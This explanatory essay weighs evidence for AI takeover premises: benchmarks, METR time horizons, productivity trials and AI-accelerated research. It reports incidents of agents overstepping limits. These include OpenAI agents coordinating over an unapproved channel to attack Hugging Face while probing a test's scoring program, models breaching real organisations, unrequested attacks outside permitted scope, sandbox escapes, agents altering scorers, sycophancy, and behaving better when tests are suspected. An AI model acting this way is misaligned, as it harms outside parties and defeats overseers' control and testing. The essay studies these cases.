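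Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose research questions, which benchmarks usually leave to people. The model's success in mathematics may not carry over to military or political strategy, which have no equivalent of Lean.

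### Hacking and persuasion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack a simulated company network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected one.

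Models have also found weaknesses in real software. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers, who can use it to fix such flaws before attackers find them.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which giving to charity needn't involve, and it compared AI with trained people who have AI tools.

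### How METR measures long tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

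An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's results correspond to an *h* of about 12 hours and a *b* of about 0.6. The formula gives that model about a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

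A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and each has a clear goal that a program can score. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by factors of ten or more.

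METR (2026) estimated that the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It estimated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR lowered some of the recent estimates in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its calculations, but the overall trend changed little.

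### Why longer horizons don't guarantee reliability

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall by half with every additional stretch of length *h*, as a radioactive substance decays:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR first measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The formula then predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

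METR's later estimates reduce the gap for that model without closing it. This table uses values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

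One likely explanation is that some tasks suit a model much better than others of the same length. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 147 minutes, but its 80% horizon would be only about 22 minutes, or 0.15 times as long. METR found this kind of variation in GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

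Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon rose by less than half. The 80% horizon matters more for a plan that allows only one attempt, and even an 80% success rate would probably be too low. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Where the measurements run out

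METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the other times are estimates. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimated task length at which it would succeed half the time depends on a handful of failures and on how the curve continues beyond the longest tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

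Cheating adds uncertainty. An agent might alter the program that scores its work, for example, instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a bigger difference than between the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

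A separate group of researchers measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Astra solved most of their tasks, so this estimate is uncertain too. This horizon matters for oversight because people can look for signs of a harmful plan in a chain of thought, but not in reasoning that a model never writes down.

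### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

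Faulty tests reject some correct solutions, which lowers scores, but models also gain points by recalling memorised solutions to problems they may not be able to solve. These errors don't simply cancel out, because near the top of the scale a model can gain points by remembering the exact solution that a faulty test expects. A higher score there may reflect better memory rather than better programming.

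Hacking tests can have the same weakness. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have remembered published attacks, or the new problems may be harder. The lower score is the better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar system.

Like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 did much better on OSWorld than on AutomationBench. In Anthropic's results, which TecAdmin reproduces, it scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 but 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%. Anyone who saw only the OSWorld score might conclude that AI agents had nearly mastered office software.

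In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. They found that many are presented as measures of a broad ability, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear definition of that ability or evidence that the tasks represent it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark can therefore rank models consistently and still be a poor measure of the ability it is named after.

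METR found a similar gap in its own field. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. They also did worse on messier tasks, which are more like real jobs.

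## What the systems do in real work and when left unsupervised

Paid work tests AI systems on jobs that nobody designed for them, and a client can reject a result that would pass every automatic check. Letting agents run unsupervised shows whether they stay within their instructions. Tests of ability don't measure this, but it matters for the premise that a machine would act against its overseers' wishes.

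### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The agents were given the original brief and files and asked for the finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects had taken the professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good.

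The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded at about six of the projects (2.5%). These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the first result with figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, which reproduces the ranking of 10 November 2026.

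| System | Ranking | Projects done as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The top score grew about 16-fold in just over a year, doubling roughly every three months. The Center for AI Safety suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The trend behind this forecast can't last, because another four months at the same rate would take the score past 100%.

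Part of the early improvement came from giving the agents more resources. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

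The July figure for Fable 5, given as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had cut the test short, according to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of any other model at the time.

The evaluators have to be people, because AI judges pass work that should fail. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that gave accurate overall scores for older AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in 3D software to notice the flaws, and AI systems are still poor at using such programs. A plan to have AI systems supervise each other could fail for the same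 reason.

Agents' success on these projects didn't depend on how long the projects took people, so METR's time horizons can't summarise the results. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. Their abilities were jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. Fears of takeover assume a machine broad enough to cope with most kinds of task, but even the best system failed at nearly 59% of the projects.

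### Short tasks and whole jobs

In the same month as the first Remote Labor Index result, OpenAI published a far more favourable one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals averaging 14 years' experience. It found that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

The two results are compatible because the tests cover different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of specific tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The projects in their own test include architecture, animation and game development, where a client needs many files that fit together. A model may write well about a house but still put the windows in different places from one drawing to the next.

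Neither test covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on both tests to go along with greater practical usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a digital profession from start to finish.

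A small test at Epoch AI supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. One organisation's standard is narrow evidence, but a model that can replace a freelancer on four projects in ten may not be able to replace a colleague, who is expected to know what the organisation wants without a complete brief.

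### Software development

AI systems do best at programming, which also has the most careful studies of productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task.

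The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their work actually took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown applied to people who knew their code very well and used the tools of early 2025. The misjudgement matters more widely because many claims about AI's usefulness rely on people's own estimates.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

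The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that aimed to double their output. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The number per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

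The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet such a target. Pressure from managers doesn't explain much of the increase in output either, because each developer's output began to rise only when that developer started to use AI. It doubled after about nine months. The developers also worked on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, an increase of only 8%. It is unclear how many of the additional bug fixes repaired mistakes that AI had introduced.

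More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

### Why gains shrink on the way to a product

Developers spend only part of their time writing code. They also decide what to build, review each other's changes, test the result and talk to users. If coding takes a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

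1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. If coding made up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, the formula would give an overall speedup of 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3 times. That matches the 30% increase in releases, but the 36% was chosen to fit, and Demirer and colleagues measured the amount of activity, not its speed. With the same share, even instant coding would speed up the whole job by only 56%.

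The formula assumes that developers can't do less of the other work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a model of this kind to estimate how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with it. One explanation for the surplus of code, raised in the discussion of his post, is that developers can now try more ideas. If good ideas are as rare as before, most of the additional code never reaches a customer.

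Review is another limit. A reviewer who receives twice as many changes has to spend less time on each or let them pile up. The company could have AI review them, but then it would have to accept the mistakes the AI misses.

A machine acting against people's wishes wouldn't have to wait for a colleague's approval or find customers, so a slow effect on software sales is weak evidence that such a machine would be slow too. But it would still have to find good ideas and detect its own errors. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, many failures came from agents that couldn't check and correct their work.

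### AI research done by AI

The intelligence explosion argument assumes that AI can improve AI. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the same weaknesses could affect both the research and the ratings.

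For *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

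METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier pace, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 and other changes for about 0.2.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Most benchmark tasks also have answers that are easy to check, so benchmarks may exaggerate progress on less clearly defined work.

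Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect. They said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't make the company faster by the same factor. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own trial with software developers had shown that such impressions can be very wrong.

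People still direct most of this research, with AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI couldn't yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model. The Indian Express quotes METR's warning of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

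In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. There were only two cases, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question, but the results suggest that agents were better at carrying out experiments than at turning them into convincing research.

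A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, showed a related weakness when Anthropic had teams of experts use it on difficult scientific problems. According to the company's report, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations but overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. A researcher with this fault would waste time on unimportant ideas, and an automated laboratory would do so on a larger scale.

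### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Faster research today doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes *m* times as much research effort as the one before, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose also that each doubling makes AI researchers more productive, which multiplies the total research effort per year by *k*. Each doubling then takes *m*/*k* times as long as the one before, so progress slows down if *m* is greater than *k*.

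If *m* is 2 and *k* is 1.5, successive doublings take 12 months, 16 months and about 21 months, so progress slows even though AI contributes more each time. If *m* is 1.5 and *k* is 2, they take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7 months. In theory, any number of doublings would then fit into 48 months, though in practice the developer would eventually run out of chips, data or time for experiments.

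METR's finding that the pace doubled fits either case, because companies get a large benefit when they first adopt good AI assistants, whether or not later benefits keep up. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident about this. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

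In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation suggests AI could improve itself without people in less than a year. The extrapolation assumes that research effort will keep growing faster than the problems get harder. He also points out that researchers had underestimated the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

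Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably crossed it already, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't triggered the threshold, but thezvi thinks the company couldn't be confident of that after METR's report. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

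The evidence therefore supports part of the premise about self-improvement. AI systems help build better ones, and the effect on a leading company is probably large enough to measure. But the premise requires them to do this without depending on human researchers, and they don't yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

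METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, examined the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed interested mainly in how the test's scoring program worked, and less in stealing the answers.

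The incident is strong evidence for some of the takeover premises. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, kept up the attack for several days, and divided the work among hundreds of copies. Coordination isn't one of the premises, but it makes them easier to meet, because a group can do things that none of its members could do alone. The agents' interest in the scoring program also suggests that they understood one fact about their own situation, that somebody was scoring them.

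The agents clearly went beyond what their overseers wanted, since a company that tests hacking skill doesn't want them to attack an outside company to learn about the test. This is a small example of the instrumental convergence that Carlsmith's argument relies on.

The agents' focus on a test's scoring program isn't evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. Developers gave them the goal of doing well in the test, and the scoring program is irrelevant to them once the test ends. A takeover would require an aim that persisted across different tasks and through attempts to correct it.

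The slow discovery is worrying in itself, because people can stop a machine only if they notice what it is doing. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, and after the victim had made it public.

### Breaches during tests at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during security tests since April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

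These breaches show that the models' hacking skills work outside a laboratory, which supports the premise about expert skill. They are weaker evidence of disobedience. If a client accidentally gives a security tester a stranger's address, the resulting break-in doesn't show that the tester is disloyal. But a careful tester would notice the mistake and stop, so the breaches may show poor judgement even where the models were trying to follow their instructions.

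The three breaches are also not good evidence that the models planned long-term or kept aims from one test to the next. They show that a developer's mistake can be enough to give a capable model access to other people's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor count on such access being hard to get.

### Tests of whether models stay within limits

The UK's AI Security Institute studied the same tendency in a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the permitted area in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

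This result is better evidence of models acting outside their instructions than the breaches at Anthropic, because the attacks were clearly beyond the assigned task. It also suggests that the tendency can grow as models become more capable. A model that can't complete an attack will look obedient even if it was willing to try. But the rate applies to a model without its usual safeguards, under conditions the institute chose to reveal dangerous behaviour, so it doesn't predict how often customers would see such behaviour.

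Anthropic's recent models moved in the opposite direction. The company placed them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

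| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't necessarily bring more violations. Training can apparently reduce them greatly. Even so, 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is more than 50 violations, and a company running thousands of agents would see them often if the rate were the same in ordinary use.

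A less reassuring explanation for the improvement is that the models suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on outside tests and reviews of internal transcripts. The suspicion fits the premise about awareness, since it requires a model to tell testing from use at least some of the time.

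### Pauses after the incidents

The developers responded by pausing some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

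On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

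OpenAI had tried to measure the problem before then with a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. It designed the test for GPT-6 Astra, which it presented at the start of September as the best of its models at following people's intentions. The later incidents show that such a test can miss behaviour that appears in a different setting or a newer model.

The pauses count against the strongest reading of the seventh premise, which includes the machine persisting when people try to stop it. OpenAI was able to shut down the training run in September. Being able to stop a run on its own computers doesn't prove that a company could stop copies running elsewhere, but it does distinguish these agents from the machine in takeover arguments.

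Commercial pressure limits how long such pauses last. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

### Self-reports, selection and faulty tests

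Most of the evidence about automated research and runaway agents comes from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to appear both fast and careful.

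METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. So it can contradict a company without losing income, as it did when it rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. But it can't easily examine a company that refuses it access. The doubling in pace applies only to Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of its competitors with the same access.

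Selection also affects the studies of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues kept only 240 of about 550 projects, partly because evaluators had to be able to view the results on a web page. They removed, for example, back-end programming, which current agents might do well, and tutoring and project management, which agents might do badly. The score could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for remote work in general.

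The known incidents are a selected sample too, because they include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Nobody can calculate how often agents break out, because the number of comparable tests without incident and the number of undetected cases are both unknown. A more capable agent might also be better at leaving no trace.

Misconfigured tests are poor experiments because nobody controlled the conditions or recorded what the model believed about its targets. Their one advantage over planned tests is that the organisations Claude breached were real, whereas a model in a carefully built simulation may notice that it is in one.

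## Why trained systems are hard to debug

An AI system with unintended aims would be much less dangerous if its developers could find and remove the cause, as programmers do with an ordinary bug. This is harder with a trained model, because its behaviour doesn't come from instructions somebody wrote.

### Faults in code and faults in models

Suppose an online shop charges customers sales tax twice. A programmer places a test order, follows the price through the program and finds two lines that both add the tax. She deletes one and writes a test that will fail if the mistake returns. Many software bugs are much harder to find, but a programmer can usually trace them to a particular instruction and change it.

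If a language model gives a customer wrong tax advice, there may be no line of code that contains the mistake. The cause may be outdated tax guides in the training data, or training that rewarded confident answers. It may be in the parameters, but there are billions of them and no single one stores the tax rate. Or the software that runs the model for users may have cut off part of the question. The system doesn't print an error message, and the wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one.

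OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a whole search for such a fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed odd metaphors asked the investigators to check for "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

Most of the goblins appeared in responses that used ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that setting. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit.

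OpenAI then examined the training by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with goblins. But goblins had also become more common in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other, and that developers had reinforced it by using some of the model's answers as training examples.

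OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex. Repeating the training without the reward would be the surest test of OpenAI's explanation, but this is very expensive for a large model. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a habit of hiding mistakes could spread in the same way and be harder to detect, because no particular word would reveal it.

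### Early accounts of the problem

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the difficulty of maintaining trained systems as "changing anything changes everything".

Most machine learning adjusts all of a system's parameters together, so changing one input can alter the weight given to others. For example, if "prize" and "winner" usually appear in the same emails, a spam filter trained this way may divide the weight between them. If a developer then removes "prize" from the inputs and retrains the filter, "winner" gets more weight, which changes the result even for emails that never contained "prize". Sculley and colleagues pointed out that changes to the training settings or the choice of data can have similar effects. A naive Bayes spam filter mostly avoids this problem because it calculates a separate ratio for each word.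 If "refund" sends too much wanted mail to the junk folder, a programmer can change that ratio and leave the others alone.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in a 2020 paper. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in other conditions. The team trained image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images or on eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera.

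They also gave an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate *β* and recovers at a rate *γ*. Cases at first grow at a rate of *β* − *γ*. This growth rate is 0.2 per day if *β* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0.1, and also if *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.3. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 94% of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 68%.

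Two language models with the same benchmark scores could similarly differ in how they treat their overseers' instructions. A developer who chooses between them by score wouldn't learn which is safer.

### Faults that the tests missed

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

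OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes a model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a system's reward can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If either change alone makes approval count for 20% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer still gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If both changes together raise approval's share to 40%, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.68.

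OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

A model's answers can also get worse when its parameters haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in its serving software that overlapped in August and September that year. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

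The third bug affected the search for the most probable next tokens. An earlier workaround had hidden it, but engineers removed that workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which calculations had run before and whether debugging tools were on.

These were ordinary software bugs, which engineers eventually traced to particular settings and operations. They were hard to notice because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests didn't show the decline that users reported. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced a confusing mixture of complaints.

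Anthropic had similar trouble with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company blames a lower default level of reasoning, an instruction to write less, and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But the software cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

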